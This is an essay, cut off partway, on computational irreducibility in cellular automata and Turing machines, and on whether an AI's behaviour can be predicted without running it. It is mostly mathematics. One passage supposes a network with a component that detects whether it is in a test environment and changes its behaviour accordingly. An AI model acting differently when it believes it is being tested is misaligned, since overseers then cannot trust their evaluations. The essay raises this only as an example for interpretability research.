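# Computational irreducibility and predicting what a neural network will do without running it

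## What it means for a process to have no shortcut

A process is computationally irreducible when no method can find its outcome with substantially less computation than the process itself uses. The motion of one planet around one star is reducible, because a formula gives the planet's position on any date without following it through the days between. Nobody has found a general formula like this for three bodies that attract one another, so astronomers calculate their motion in small steps. The physicist Stephen Wolfram began to argue in the early 1980s that systems without such formulas are very common. In his October 2019 essay *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, he contrasted this idea with an older assumption of the mathematical sciences, that a clever enough person with the right model of a system can predict it with far less effort than the system's own evolution takes.

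A shortcut is any method that answers a question about a process with substantially less computation than running it. Whether shortcuts exist matters for neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, because developers mostly find out what a network will do by running it, even though they can inspect every number and operation in it. The idea of irreducibility is older than these systems and is easiest to see in the much simpler ones that Wolfram studied.

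### Cellular automata and a shortcut that works

John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam introduced cellular automata in the 1940s as a possible way to simulate self-reproduction. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each with one of a few colors, that all change together in discrete steps according to a fixed local rule. In the elementary ones the grid is a single row, the colors are black and white, and a cell's next color depends only on its own color and the colors of its two immediate neighbors. Three cells can have eight combinations of colors, and a rule assigns a new color to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. Wolfram numbered them by writing black as 1 and white as 0 and reading the eight results as a binary number. Three of them matter here:

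| Left, center, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Wolfram wrote about these rules in papers in the 1980s and made them the center of his book *A New Kind of Science* (2002). Most of the 256 rules, when started from a single black cell, produce a pattern that dies out, repeats or forms nested triangles. A few, including Rule 30, produce patterns in which nobody has found an overall order.

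Rule 90 produces an intricate pattern but has a complete shortcut. A cell turns black when exactly one of its two neighbors was black. If black is 1 and white is 0, the cell's new value is the sum of its neighbors' values modulo 2 (the remainder after division by 2). Suppose the pattern starts with one black cell at position 0. Each cell's value is added to both neighbors at every step, so, before taking remainders, the number at position x after t steps is the number of routes from 0 to x made of t one-cell moves. A route with k moves to the right has t − k moves to the left, so it ends at x = k − (t − k), which gives k = (t + x)/2. The number of such routes is the binomial coefficient C(t, k), which counts the ways to choose which k of the t moves go right. The cell is black when C(t, k) is odd. If t + x is odd, or x is more than t cells from the start, there are no routes and the cell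 is white.

This is already a formula, though not obviously one that is quick to compute, since binomial coefficients get enormous. A theorem that Édouard Lucas proved in the 1870s makes it quick. In the modulo 2 case, if t is written in binary with k below it, C(t, k) is odd exactly when every 1 in k stands under a 1 in t. After five steps, for instance, t is 101 in binary. The values of k that satisfy this condition are 000, 001, 100 and 101 (0, 1, 4 and 5 in decimal), so the black cells are at x = −5, −3, 3 and 5.

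Now take a million steps and ask for the color of the cell at x = 999,872. Here k = (1,000,000 + 999,872)/2 = 999,936, and the two numbers in binary are

```
t = 1,000,000    1111 0100 0010 0100 0000
k =   999,936    1111 0100 0010 0000 0000
```

Each 1 in the lower line has a 1 above it, so the cell is black. This method avoids computing the binomial coefficient, which has 295 digits. Comparing 20 pairs of binary digits replaces a simulation of about 10^12 cell updates. The pattern widens by two cells at every step, so simulating t steps takes roughly t² updates.

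The comparison slightly overstates the shortcut's advantage. This cell is close to the right-hand edge of the pattern, and only about 6.5 × 10^7 of the earlier cells can influence it, so a careful simulator would update only those. The cell at x = 48,576 is a fairer test because it depends on about 2.5 × 10^11 earlier cells. Its k is 524,288, which in binary is a 1 followed by nineteen 0s. That 1 also stands under a 1, so this cell is black too, and the shortcut again takes 20 comparisons.

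Rule 90 is an additive automaton, which means its new values are sums of old ones. Mathematicians have an established algebraic theory of these automata. In *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata*, Nersissian (2026) counts Lucas's criterion among the standard tools for studying such patterns.

### Rule 30 and its prize question

Rule 30 makes a cell black when either its left neighbor is black or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbor is black, but not both. If p, q and r are the values of the left, center and right cells, with 1 for black and 0 for white, the new value is p + q + r + qr modulo 2. Without the product qr, this would be Rule 150, another additive rule. Wolfram points out that the column next to the center of Rule 150's pattern has a recipe as short as Rule 90's: write the step number n in binary and check whether the number of 0s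 at its end is even or odd. That takes about log n operations. Counting routes works for additive rules because the effect of two black cells together is the sum of their separate effects. The product qr makes this untrue of Rule 30, so this kind of method fails.

Rule 30, started from one black cell, produces a center column that begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and continues without any visible pattern. Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about this column. Does it ever start repeating? Do 1s and 0s occur equally often in the long run? Does finding its nth cell take a number of operations that grows at least in proportion to n?

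The third question is close to asking whether Rule 30 is irreducible, but not quite the same. Running the rule for n steps takes on the order of n² cell updates. A method that needed only n^1.5 operations would reduce the work by a factor of a thousand at n = 1,000,000 and would surely count as a shortcut, yet the answer to the prize question could still be "yes" because its threshold is O(n). Wolfram calls that choice "somewhat arbitrary" and does not doubt that someone could get below n², since few of the possible patches of cells ever occur in the pattern. A method that needs fewer than n operations looks much harder to find.

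All three questions still appear to be open. Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, an amateur project's page from October 2026, lists them as open, and research papers from the month before agree, to the extent that they address the questions. Progress so far has been on special cases. Erica Jen proved in 1986 that no two columns of the pattern can both become periodic, which leaves open whether one can. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) rules out a center column that stays one color forever, but no other repeating pattern. If the center column did eventually repeat, that would settle the third question, because the remainder when n is divided by the period would give the color of the nth cell. Wolfram found no repetition in the column's first billion cells.

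A machine with a handful of internal states can carry out Rule 150's recipe by reading the binary digits of n from the lowest upward. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) uses the first 131,072 cells of Rule 30's center column to show that any machine of this type that produced the column would need at least 8,191 states. This excludes only small digit-reading machines. A larger one, or a program whose memory grows with n, could still produce the column.

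Lower bounds of this kind are rare in general, because proving that no shortcut exists means ruling out every possible program. Wolfram notes that most known explicit lower bounds are little more than the time it takes to read the input.

### Work, depth and Rule 110

"Less computation" can mean less work or less depth. Work is the total number of elementary operations in a computation, and depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that must happen one after another. Adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, so the work is 1,023. With enough processors, one can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and finish in ten rounds, so the depth is 10. Running Rule 30 for a million steps takes about 10^12 operations and has a depth of about a million, because processors can update all the cells in a row at once but need the previous row to do so.

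Complexity theorists sort problems by how these quantities grow with the size of the input. Three classes matter for neural networks.

- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the input size, such as n² or n³.
- NC contains the problems in P that many processors can solve in very few successive steps, bounded by a power of the logarithm of the input size. Adding a list of numbers is in NC.
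- TC0 contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve, where a gate may take any number of inputs and may take a majority vote among them. The depth stays the same however long the input is. Rule 90's digit test fits easily: once k is available, one layer compares the digits and a last gate checks that every comparison came out right.

Every problem in TC0 is in NC, and every problem in NC is in P. Theorists believe that some problems in P are not in NC, so no practical number of processors would make them fast. The candidates are the P-complete problems. Every problem in P can be translated into any of these by a simple procedure, so if one of them were in NC, all of P would be.

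The cellular automaton Rule 110 is an example. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) describes the rule as changing 0s to 1s where the value to the right is 1, and 1s to 0s where both neighbors are 1. The resulting patterns contain localized structures that travel and collide. In Wolfram Science's *History [of universality in 1D cellular automata]*, Wolfram recounts suggesting in 1984 that automata that behave this way should be universal, meaning that they can carry out any computation given a suitable starting state. Cook proved this for Rule 110 by encoding an arbitrary Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, in a central pattern with specially built repeating patterns to its left and right.

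Cook's original construction was exponentially slow, so it left open whether predicting Rule 110 for a moderate number of steps is hard. In *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* (2006), Neary and Woods showed that Rule 110 simulates Turing machines with only a polynomial slowdown, and that predicting t steps of it is therefore P-complete. *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007) gives the slowdown as about t³ log t steps of Rule 110 for t steps of the Turing machine, with an improvement to t² log t.

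This is some of the best evidence that a very simple process can lack shortcuts, but P-completeness only concerns depth, the number of parallel rounds a method needs. If NC and P differ, no parallel method can predict t steps of Rule 110 in a number of rounds bounded by a power of log t. A method that cut the work from t² to t^1.5, or the depth from t to the square root of t, would still be consistent with the theorem. *Nontrivial Turmites are Turing-universal* (2017), a paper on a different kind of simple machine, therefore goes too far when it explains P-completeness as meaning that the naive step-by-step method is optimal.

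The result also concerns the worst case over starting rows. Some rows encode hard computations, and a method that handled all rows would have to handle those. The result does not show that the pattern from one black cell, or from a typical random row, is hard to predict. Wolfram makes the same point about universality, which guarantees that certain initial conditions exist but does not settle whether any particular one is among them. The theorem for Rule 110 is about specially built starting rows, and there is no theorem for Rule 30, where the question is about the simplest starting row.

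### Why "you must run every step" is hard to define

Wolfram's informal idea is that the only way to reach the nth state of a process is to go through all the states before it. Zwirn and Delahaye tried to turn this into a definition in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) and found that the obvious attempts fail.

Any single answer has a trivial shortcut. If cell 1,000,000 is black, the fastest program for finding its color just prints "black". A sensible definition therefore has to require one program that works for every n. Speed also depends on the type of computer. A Turing machine with one tape needs on the order of n² steps to decide whether a string of n symbols is a palindrome, while a machine with two tapes needs on the order of n. Constant factors mean little, because for any such machine one can build another that runs, say, ten times faster by doing more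 in each step. The useful measure is how fast the number of steps grows with n on a fixed type of machine.

Suppose a program computes a slightly garbled version of each row of Rule 30, one after another, and corrects the garbling only at the end. It never produces the automaton's actual intermediate rows, but it isn't a shortcut, because it still computes a version of every row. The definition therefore has to count it as following the same path as the automaton.

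Zwirn and Delahaye also considered two existing measures of complexity. The first, algorithmic complexity, is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. It doesn't capture irreducibility, because a rule that only adds a black cell at each end of a black bar produces rows whose complexity grows in the required way, yet the bar is easy to predict. The second, Charles Bennett's logical depth, measures how long the shortest program for a string takes to run. It fails for processes that output only 0 or 1, since a single digit always has low depth, however long the process takes to compute it. They concluded that irreducibility depends on how the states in a sequence relate to each other and can't be detected from any single state.

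Their own definition goes in three steps.

1. An enumerating machine for an automaton takes a number n and writes out states 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n, in order. Let T(n) be the time that the most efficient such machine needs.
2. An approximation is a machine that, on its way to the nth result, writes down a series of intermediate results r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, in order, from which one fixed auxiliary program can recover the true states. The recovery must be quick. The time for it has to become negligible next to T(n)/n, the average time per step of the enumeration.
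3. The automaton is irreducible if every machine that computes its nth state for all n is an approximation in this sense.

Allowing approximations deals with the garbled copy and also shortens the proof of the main theorem, which is that no machine can compute the nth state of an irreducible automaton faster than T(n) by more than a constant factor. Take any machine M that computes this state. By definition M is an approximation, so one can build a second machine that does what M does but stops at each intermediate result to recover the true state. The stops add negligible time. The second machine is an enumerating machine, and no enumerating machine beats T(n) by more than a constant factor, so M can't either.

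The converse does not hold, because a process with no fast method might still have a slow one that uses quite different steps. Anyone who wants to predict a system cares about how long the prediction takes, not which steps it uses, so the weaker condition, which concerns only speed, is the useful one.

*Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (Zwirn, 2013) corrects the definition, which required the recovery time to be negligible next to n. That is impossible for an automaton whose rows grow with n, because writing out a recovered row already takes time proportional to n. A full simulation of such an automaton takes about n² time, or about n per step on average, so the revised definition allows a recovery time of the same order as the average step. The paper also distinguishes strongly irreducible functions, for which every program must follow the path for every n, from irreducible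 ones, for which this holds for infinitely many n. For example, a function that gives the values of a strongly irreducible process at odd n and 1 at even n is irreducible but not strongly irreducible.

Nobody has proved that a particular process people already care about meets the definition. A standard theorem does guarantee that there are functions a machine can compute in about n² log² n steps but no machine can compute in about n². For natural examples, though, Zwirn and Delahaye could only list candidates in 2011, among them Rule 30, Rule 110, the nth prime and the powers of 2 in decimal notation. Including the powers of 2 looks like a mistake, because repeated squaring jumps from the 1,000th power to the 2,000th without computing the ones between. Zwirn's later paper describes this shortcut for powers of 3. If specialists can list a process with a well-known shortcut as likely irreducible,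 then the fact that nobody sees a shortcut in Rule 30 is only moderate evidence that there is none.

### Undecidability, chaos and randomness

Three other reasons why a deterministic system can be hard to predict often get mixed up with this one.

A question is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly in all cases, however long it runs. The classic example is whether a given program will ever stop. Irreducibility concerns a definite number of steps, so running the process always gives the answer. Both can occur in the same system. Griffeath and Moore, in *Life Without Death is P-complete*, studied a class of two-dimensional automata for which predicting a finite stretch of time is P-complete, while the long-term fate of patterns on a periodic background is undecidable.

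Chaos is sensitivity to the starting point, which means that a tiny error in the initial measurement grows until the forecast is useless. The problem is missing information, so it disappears when the initial state is known exactly, as it is for a program. A process can also be sensitive and still have a shortcut. In Rule 90, the effect of changing one cell in the starting row spreads outward by one cell per step in both directions, but the digit test works as well as before.

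A sequence is random in the statistical sense if it has no detectable bias or correlation. Rule 30's center column has passed every such test that Wolfram tried, and for years his company's software used Rule 30 as a source of random numbers. But a sequence whose digits are perfectly balanced can still have a shortcut. The sequence 123456789101112..., formed by writing the whole numbers in order, contains every block of digits as often in the long run as a random sequence would, yet simple arithmetic gives its nth digit directly. In the stricter, algorithmic sense, a long sequence is random if it has no description much shorter than itself. Rule 30's column is not random in this sense, because a one-line rule generates it.

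### What a neural network computes, and what one might predict about it

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights, whose values are learned in training. The input is a list of numbers that passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear operation. The intermediate numbers are called activations. One evaluation of the network, from input to output, is called a forward pass.

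A language model is a network that processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One forward pass gives a probability for every possible next token. A small program picks one, appends it to the input and runs the network again. Generation refers to both this loop and the text it produces. An agent is a language model connected to software tools. Some of its output consists of commands, such as a web search or a line of code to execute, and the results go back into its input. The trajectory is the full record of outputs, commands and results.

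A forward pass goes through a number of layers fixed in advance. Generating text repeats the pass hundreds or thousands of times, and each pass depends on the tokens that earlier ones produced. An agent's run also depends on things outside the network, such as the contents of a web page or a customer's reply. Wolfram has applied irreducibility to neural networks as well, but a shortcut could exist for one of these three processes and not for another.

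Whether a process has a shortcut also depends on what one wants to predict. The hardest target is the exact output, meaning every token of a text or every cell in a row of a cellular automaton. A second target is one property of the output, such as whether a text contains a refusal or whether a program the model wrote will run. A third is an average over many inputs, such as the share of requests that a model refuses.

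Nobody has a fast method for finding the exact row that Rule 30 produces a million steps after starting from one black cell, but some single cells of that row are easy to predict. On the right-hand side of the pattern, every diagonal parallel to the edge repeats with a period that is a power of 2, so you can find the color of a cell a few places in from the edge from the remainder when the step number is divided by the period. The periods grow with distance from the edge (the 54th diagonal repeats only after 4,194,304 rows), and the center column gets farther from the edge at every step, so this method is no use for the center column, which is the subject of the prizes. The average over starting rows is even easier to predict. If each cell of the starting row is independently black or white with equal chance, a cell at any later step is black with probability exactly one half. This follows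 without running any steps, because the left neighbor's color either flips the result or leaves it alone, but it doesn't help predict the row that starts from one black cell.

We also have to specify what the predictor may use. It may have part of the run, such as the activations of the first few layers, the first hundred tokens of an answer, or the first ten actions of an agent. The computation for that part then counts toward the prediction, and only the rest can be saved. It may have the weights but no run. For a typical network, reading each weight once takes about as many operations as a forward pass on one token, so a method that goes through all the weights can save work only if its answer replaces many passes. Or the predictor may have only records of past behavior, like someone who has the first billion colors of Rule 30's center column but has never seen the rule. Predicting from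 records can take very little computation once the predictor exists, but somebody had to run the system to get the records, and that computation belongs in the comparison unless the runs would have happened anyway.

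## The argument that neural networks can only be run

Several writers have applied irreducibility to neural networks and concluded that, in general, the only way to find out what a network will do is to run it. Wolfram gave the most detailed version of this argument in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (August 2024). He wanted to see what happens inside trained systems, so he built some that were much simpler than ordinary networks and could be drawn in full, like the pattern of a cellular automaton.

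### Wolfram's minimal models

Wolfram trained an ordinary small network of about 100 weights to compute a function that jumps between 0 and 1. Every unit in such a network receives numbers from all the units in the previous layer. He then arranged the units in a mesh, where each one received input from at most two others. The mesh network had about the same number of weights and also learned the function.

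Wolfram next used a model with no continuous numbers, which he calls a rule array. It is like a cellular automaton, except that each position at each step has its own choice between two rules, such as Rule 4 and Rule 146. These choices serve as the weights. To train the array, he switched the rule at one randomly chosen place, ran the array, and kept the change unless the result was further from the goal. One goal was a pattern that starts from a single black cell and dies out after exactly 50 steps. Training achieved this, and different sequences of random changes produced quite different arrays. After 50,000 attempted changes, a rule array also learned a version of the jumping function in which the input is the position of a black cell in the first row and the output is its position in the last.

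Wolfram could follow every cell of the trained arrays, but in most of them he found no mechanism made of parts with identifiable functions. He could construct a simple solution for the 50-step goal by hand, using the second rule just once, in the right place. Random changes usually led to a messier solution instead.

He concluded that training searches the wide variety of things that simple programs do and keeps "some quite wild computation" that happens to give the right results, rather than assembling a mechanism. He compares this to building a wall from stones that were lying around, where no theory explains the pattern of the finished wall. On his account, irreducibility produces the variety and also makes the effects of small changes random enough that the search rarely gets stuck. He also argues that if people want to know in advance what a system will do, they have to make it reducible,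 and then it is "not able to access the full power of computation".

### Other versions of the argument

The policy writer Dean Ball discusses Wolfram's essay in *On AI "Black Boxes"*, a response to US senators who wanted to consider explainability requirements for high-risk uses of AI. Ball compares neural networks to markets and biological evolution. He thinks such systems are usually irreducible because they grow out of a long search for what works, without anyone designing them in detail. He expects some of what a network has learned to have no rational explanation. Still, he believes engineers will make networks "fairly predictable, maybe even very predictable", though perhaps never perfectly so.

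*The limited upside of interpretability*, a 2022 essay, argues that interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, probably cannot predict what an advanced agent will do in the world. The argument draws on ecology, where Beckage and colleagues had attributed the irreducibility of ecosystems to the difficulty of stating in advance which features of a niche matter, the complexity of ecological communities, and their potential to create new niches. The essay's author expects the same of AI systems and their surroundings. Even when someone can specify the environment completely, the author thinks running the agent in it is the most efficient way to predict its behavior: "There is no shortcut, such as one based on the agent's internal data." But the author does expect coarse models, such as those of game theory, to give reliable predictions of limited scope.

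Wolfram's 2026 essays show no change of view. In *Towards a Theory of Bugs* (July), he wrote that where there is irreducibility, "nothing short of explicitly running a computation will determine what will happen". In *What's the Future for Pure Math Research in the Age of AI?* (September), he wrote that language models represent the ideas in the mathematical literature in a way "we don't yet scientifically understand". *Endless Forms Most Beautiful and Most Wonderful* (October) applies adaptive evolution and irreducibility to biological form.

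Put together, the argument has three premises:

1. Neural networks can carry out computations that have no shortcut.
2. Training rewards only correct outputs, so the computations that trained networks carry out are usually of this kind.
3. If a computation has no shortcut, then neither do the questions that people ask about its results.

If all three premises hold, the only way to find out what a network will do is to run it. The conclusion needs all three, and none of these writers accepts the third without exceptions.

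The claim about capacity is the easiest to accept, but the term "irreducibility" strictly applies only to a family of larger and larger arrays, or to a network that runs again and again. Irreducibility describes how the amount of computation grows with the number of steps, and a rule array with 50 rows always has 50 steps. Capacity is also weak evidence of use, since a laptop can run any program that fits in its memory but may only be adding two numbers.

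### Do trained networks use irreducible computation?

Wolfram's evidence for this is that his trained arrays look complicated and that he couldn't find a mechanism in most of them. He says training ends up using what "we can expect to be" irreducible processes, but he doesn't prove it for any array. The expectation rests on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, a hypothesis that nearly all systems whose behavior isn't obviously simple perform equally sophisticated computations. In *Can AI Solve Science?* he infers that a predictor would have to be "infinitely smarter" than such a system to jump ahead of it. This doesn't follow directly, because two machines can be capable of the same computations and still need very different numbers of steps to reach the same answer.

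Some of the best examples of shortcuts come from Wolfram's own work. *A New Kind of Science* includes a ten-color automaton whose successive rows are the decimal digits of the powers of 2. Its pattern looks complex, but repeated squaring gives any cell of row n in about n(log n)³ operations instead of n². In *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation*, from January 2026, he ran all 4,096 Turing machines with two internal states and two symbols. Two of them return the input number unchanged, which another machine does in one step, but they can take about 2^(n+2) steps on a number with n binary digits, or more than four million for 20 digits.

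The same survey also supports Wolfram's side. For eight of the functions these machines compute, the fastest machine needs about 2n² steps in the worst case. Since he checked every machine with two states, this proves that none of them is faster, but a larger machine could be.

The training method also matters. To get a pattern that died out after a set number of steps, Wolfram started with an array that had the same rule everywhere and tried making whichever single change helped most. This produced a solution he calls "mechanical". The same method got stuck on the jumping function. He also built an array by hand from the formula for Rule 30's update. It was readable and worked correctly, but it was larger than the arrays that random changes produced for such functions. We can't tell from arrays this small whether the extra size needed for readability would stay manageable in a network with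 billions of weights.

### Do the questions people ask have no shortcut either?

Parts of a system can be easy to predict even when the whole system is hard to predict. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld constructed a cellular automaton like this in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004). Each cell holds a letter, a or b, and a digit, 0 or 1. The letters follow Rule 110 and the digits follow Rule 128, which makes a cell black (1) only if it and both its neighbors were black. Predicting the full state is at least as hard as predicting Rule 110. But anyone who only wants a digit can ignore the letters and use a shortcut, because after t steps a cell is black exactly when all 2t + 1 cells within distance t of it were black at the start.

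Wolfram's trained arrays are a less artificial example. Although the array that learned the jumping function is messy, one can nearly always predict its output on the training inputs by evaluating the function. Training makes this shortcut possible, because the developer knows which function the array was trained to compute. The shortcut becomes unreliable outside the training examples. When Wolfram tried starting rows with several black cells, which he had not used in training, the most common result was a blank row. The next most common was a clean 0 or 1, and some starting rows gave both at once. He found no simple description of which starting rows lead to which result.

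One commenter on *The limited upside of interpretability* made a similar point about networks. Nobody can predict the moves of AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, without running it, but someone who roughly knows how it works can predict that it will win. Similarly, researchers might find a part of a network that checks whether the network is still in a test environment, and see that the network's behavior depends on the result. The essay's author agreed that exact prediction was hopeless and remained "somewhat pessimistic" about coarse prediction.

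Wolfram calls these exceptions pockets of computational reducibility, and holds that every irreducible system contains infinitely many of them. He regards science as largely the study of such pockets. Human language may have a large one. In *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI*, an interview with the magazine Reason, he said language models had shown that language is "easier to predict than we thought". But a network that predicts text well may still take as much computation to predict as to run.

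### What a conserved quantity can settle

Some pockets come from a quantity that never changes, or that changes in only one direction. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic in which a black cell is a car that moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty and otherwise waits. Cars never appear or disappear, so a ring of 1,000 cells that starts with 600 cars always has 400 empty cells. Each car that moves needs its own empty cell directly ahead, so at most 400 cars can move at each step and at least 200 must wait. This is true for every starting arrangement of the 600 cars, and it can be worked out without running a simulation.

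The method also works for a system whose behavior is more complicated than rule 184's. In his July 2026 essay, Wolfram examined three-color automata that are supposed to turn a block of n colored cells into a block of 2n. One of them produces a disorderly pattern that takes about 9n steps to settle, with random-looking fluctuations. Wolfram showed that this pattern always stays contained, which isn't obvious from looking at it. The white boundary on its right can only stay in place or move left. It would stop advancing for good only if the pattern inside died out, which the rule makes impossible. So the boundary eventually clears the whole disorderly region, whatever n is. Wolfram found no such argument for another automaton that looks much the same. He ran it for n up to 100,000 without a failure, but it could still fail for a larger n.

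### Simpler automata that predict complicated ones

Israeli and Goldenfeld searched systematically for pockets of reducibility by coarse-graining, which means replacing a detailed description of a system with a simpler one that keeps only some features. They divided the row into blocks of N cells and used a fixed table to turn each block into a single new cell. Then they looked for an automaton that updates the new cells correctly. For every starting row, running the original for N steps and then coarse-graining had to give exactly the same row as coarse-graining first and then running the new automaton for one step.

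Rule 146 shows how this can work. It makes a cell black when the cell and its neighbors were 111, 100 or 001, where 1 is black, and its pattern looks random. Two adjacent black cells can only come from 1111 or 1001, and 1001 can't be extended to give a third, so three black cells in a row can only come from five in a row. Long black stretches therefore lose one cell at each end per step, and no new ones form. If the cells are grouped into blocks of three, a block is all black after three steps exactly when it and both neighboring blocks were all black before. The all-black blocks therefore follow Rule 128, which has the shortcut described above.

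The results differ a lot in how much they keep:

| Original | Coarse version | Block size | What the coarse version tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 146 | Rule 128 | 3 | Which blocks are all black |
| Rule 105 | Rule 150 | 2 | Which pairs of cells match |
| Rule 184 | A three-color automaton | 2 | How many cars each pair of cells holds |
| Rule 110 | Rule 0 (everything turns white) | 5 | That the sequence 01010 never appears after the start |

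The two physicists coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The other 16 were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the versions of each made by swapping left and right, black and white, or both. Rule 154 behaves simply, so failing to coarse-grain a rule is poor evidence that it is irreducible. They suspected that they had failed only because they lacked the computing power.

The rules are less predictable than the figure of 240 suggests, because a coarse version doesn't have to be simple. One coarse version of Rule 110, using blocks of six cells, has 63 colors instead of the 64 needed for a full description. Coarse-graining can discard two kinds of information. Some distinctions between blocks disappear within a few steps, so ignoring them loses nothing in the long run. The 63-color version drops only a distinction of this kind. Other distinctions affect an ever wider area of the fine pattern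 but never affect the coarse one. Israeli and Goldenfeld point out that coarse-graining can turn a complex rule into a simple one only by discarding distinctions of the second kind, as it does when it turns Rule 146 into Rule 128.

The coarse prediction that remains may be of little use. In Rule 146, a block is all black after 30 steps only if 63 particular cells were all black at the start. For a random starting row the chance of this is 2^−63, so the coarse prediction is practically always "no". The two physicists call their result for Rule 110 trivial, and they looked for a better one among other universal automata. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006) describes a universal 14-color automaton, designed by Albert and Culik, that has a four-color coarse version in which nothing ever changes. The coarse version correctly tracks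 three kinds of persistent structure and ignores everything else. To get it, the physicists had to fill in entries in the rule table that the original design left open, and they chose to have the cell keep its color in those cases.

This refutes the third premise as a general rule, since irreducible systems can have predictable features. Those features may not include the ones people care about, so each case has to be checked separately.

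### Trying to outrun small Turing machines

Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011), in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, measured how often a simple kind of extrapolation works. They ran all Turing machines with three states and two symbols on the inputs 0 to 20, for up to 1,000 steps each. When a machine stopped on some inputs but not others, they used a program that looks for formulas behind number sequences to predict the missing results from the finished runs. The program had to get the output, the number of steps and the amount of tape right. They then checked its predictions by running the machines for longer.

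They tested 1,684 machines in this way, after removing mirror-image duplicates. On the first attempt the program made wrong predictions for 45 machines and missed values for another 108. After they changed it to focus on the later values in each sequence, it made no wrong predictions and failed on eight machines, or about 0.5%. In a sample of 30,955 four-state machines it failed on 69, or about 0.2%. That sample was probably easier than average, since it included only machines whose first results matched functions already seen in smaller machines.

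Most machines this small do something repetitive, so a high success rate is unsurprising. The program failed on the eight three-state machines that used the most time and tape, one of which ran for 894,481,409 steps, because their outputs grew too fast for it to find a formula. Extrapolation therefore failed on the machines for which it would have saved the most computation.

A shortcut can also fail without warning. Wolfram's July essay describes a four-state machine that adds 1 to every number from 0 to 62 but returns 72 when given 63. Anyone who had tested only the first 63 inputs would have thought "add 1" was a perfect shortcut. Predictors trained on a neural network's past behavior could fail in the same way.

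### Shortcuts that exist but cannot be found

Wolfram and the others' best reply is that a shortcut is no use until somebody finds it. Wolfram grants that large machine-learning systems show regularities, such as their smooth training-error curves. But he doubts that these regularities must reveal anything about how the systems process information, and he sees no guarantee that the pockets of reducibility will match the questions people want to ask.

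Theory partly supports this argument. Zenil and colleagues note that a procedure that could always produce the fastest program for a task could also decide whether any given program ever stops, which no procedure can do. So no general method can find the best shortcut. This result leaves open whether people can find good shortcuts for particular networks.

Searching for a coarse-grained description can take a lot of computation. For blocks of N cells, there are 2^(2^N) − 2 ways to label each possible block black or white without giving all of them the same color, which is 65,534 for N = 4 and about 1.8 × 10^19 for N = 6. Israeli and Goldenfeld found a much better way to search. They treated two kinds of block as the same, worked out which others they then had to treat as the same, and continued until the description was consistent or everything had merged. If a block size allows any coarse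 version, trying every starting pair will find one, and for N = 6 there are only 2,016 pairs. But the method still needs a table of what happens to every combination of three neighboring blocks, which has 8^N entries, or about 10^18 at N = 20. Rule 30 could have a useful coarse description at that size that nobody could find this way.

Machine learning is another way to look for shortcuts, and Wolfram tried it on a cellular automaton. He trained a network with 59 layers and about 800,000 weights on 32 million examples to continue a pattern 64 cells wide from its first 64 rows. It got the simple parts right. In the complicated parts it was often roughly right at first, but its predictions got steadily worse after it made a mistake. Wolfram noted sudden improvements during training and couldn't rule out more. The network was also small by current standards, so for both reasons the result is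 weak evidence about what shortcuts a larger network could find.

The reply is a strong objection to anyone who promises that a prediction requiring little computation will always be available, but a much weaker reason not to look for one. A developer who wants to know the same thing about millions of runs can justify a search that takes a lot of computation, because that computation is spread over all of them. Wolfram similarly advised in *A New Kind of Science* that it is always worth trying the traditional methods, because nobody can know in advance how far reducibility goes in a particular system.

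## How much of the arithmetic in one forward pass can be skipped

A language model performs almost the same operations whatever text it is given, so the amount of computation there is to save in one forward pass depends only on the size of the model and the length of the input.

### Counting the operations

Most of the work in a forward pass is multiplying lists of activations by matrices of weights. A matrix that turns a list of b numbers into a list of a numbers contains ab weights. Each of the a results takes b multiplications and b − 1 additions, which makes just under 2ab operations in total, or about two per weight. A dense model uses all its weights on every token, so one with 70 billion weights needs about 2 × 7 × 10^10 = 1.4 × 10^11 operations per token.

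A mixture-of-experts model computes with only a few blocks of its weights for each token, which a small part of the network selects. A model with 700 billion weights that uses 40 billion per token needs about 8 × 10^10 operations per token, fewer than a dense model a tenth of its size.

The rule leaves out attention, the step that lets the computation for one token use information from others. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have an attention step in every layer. The layer computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the token's query with every available key (it multiplies matching entries and adds the results), which gives a score for each pair. Then it exponentiates the scores and uses them as weights in an average of the values. For a query q, the result is

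```
sum over j of exp(q · k_j) v_j   divided by   sum over j of exp(q · k_j)
```

where k_j and v_j are the key and value of token j. In Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2022), in *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention*, the count for n tokens with vectors of length d is on the order of n²d steps for the scores and n²d for the averages, plus about n² for the exponentials and divisions.

Suppose the 70-billion-weight model has 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers, which is common for a model this size. In each layer, computing a new token's scores takes 2 × 8,192 operations per earlier token, and computing its averages takes the same number. Over 80 layers, that makes about 2.6 million operations per earlier token.

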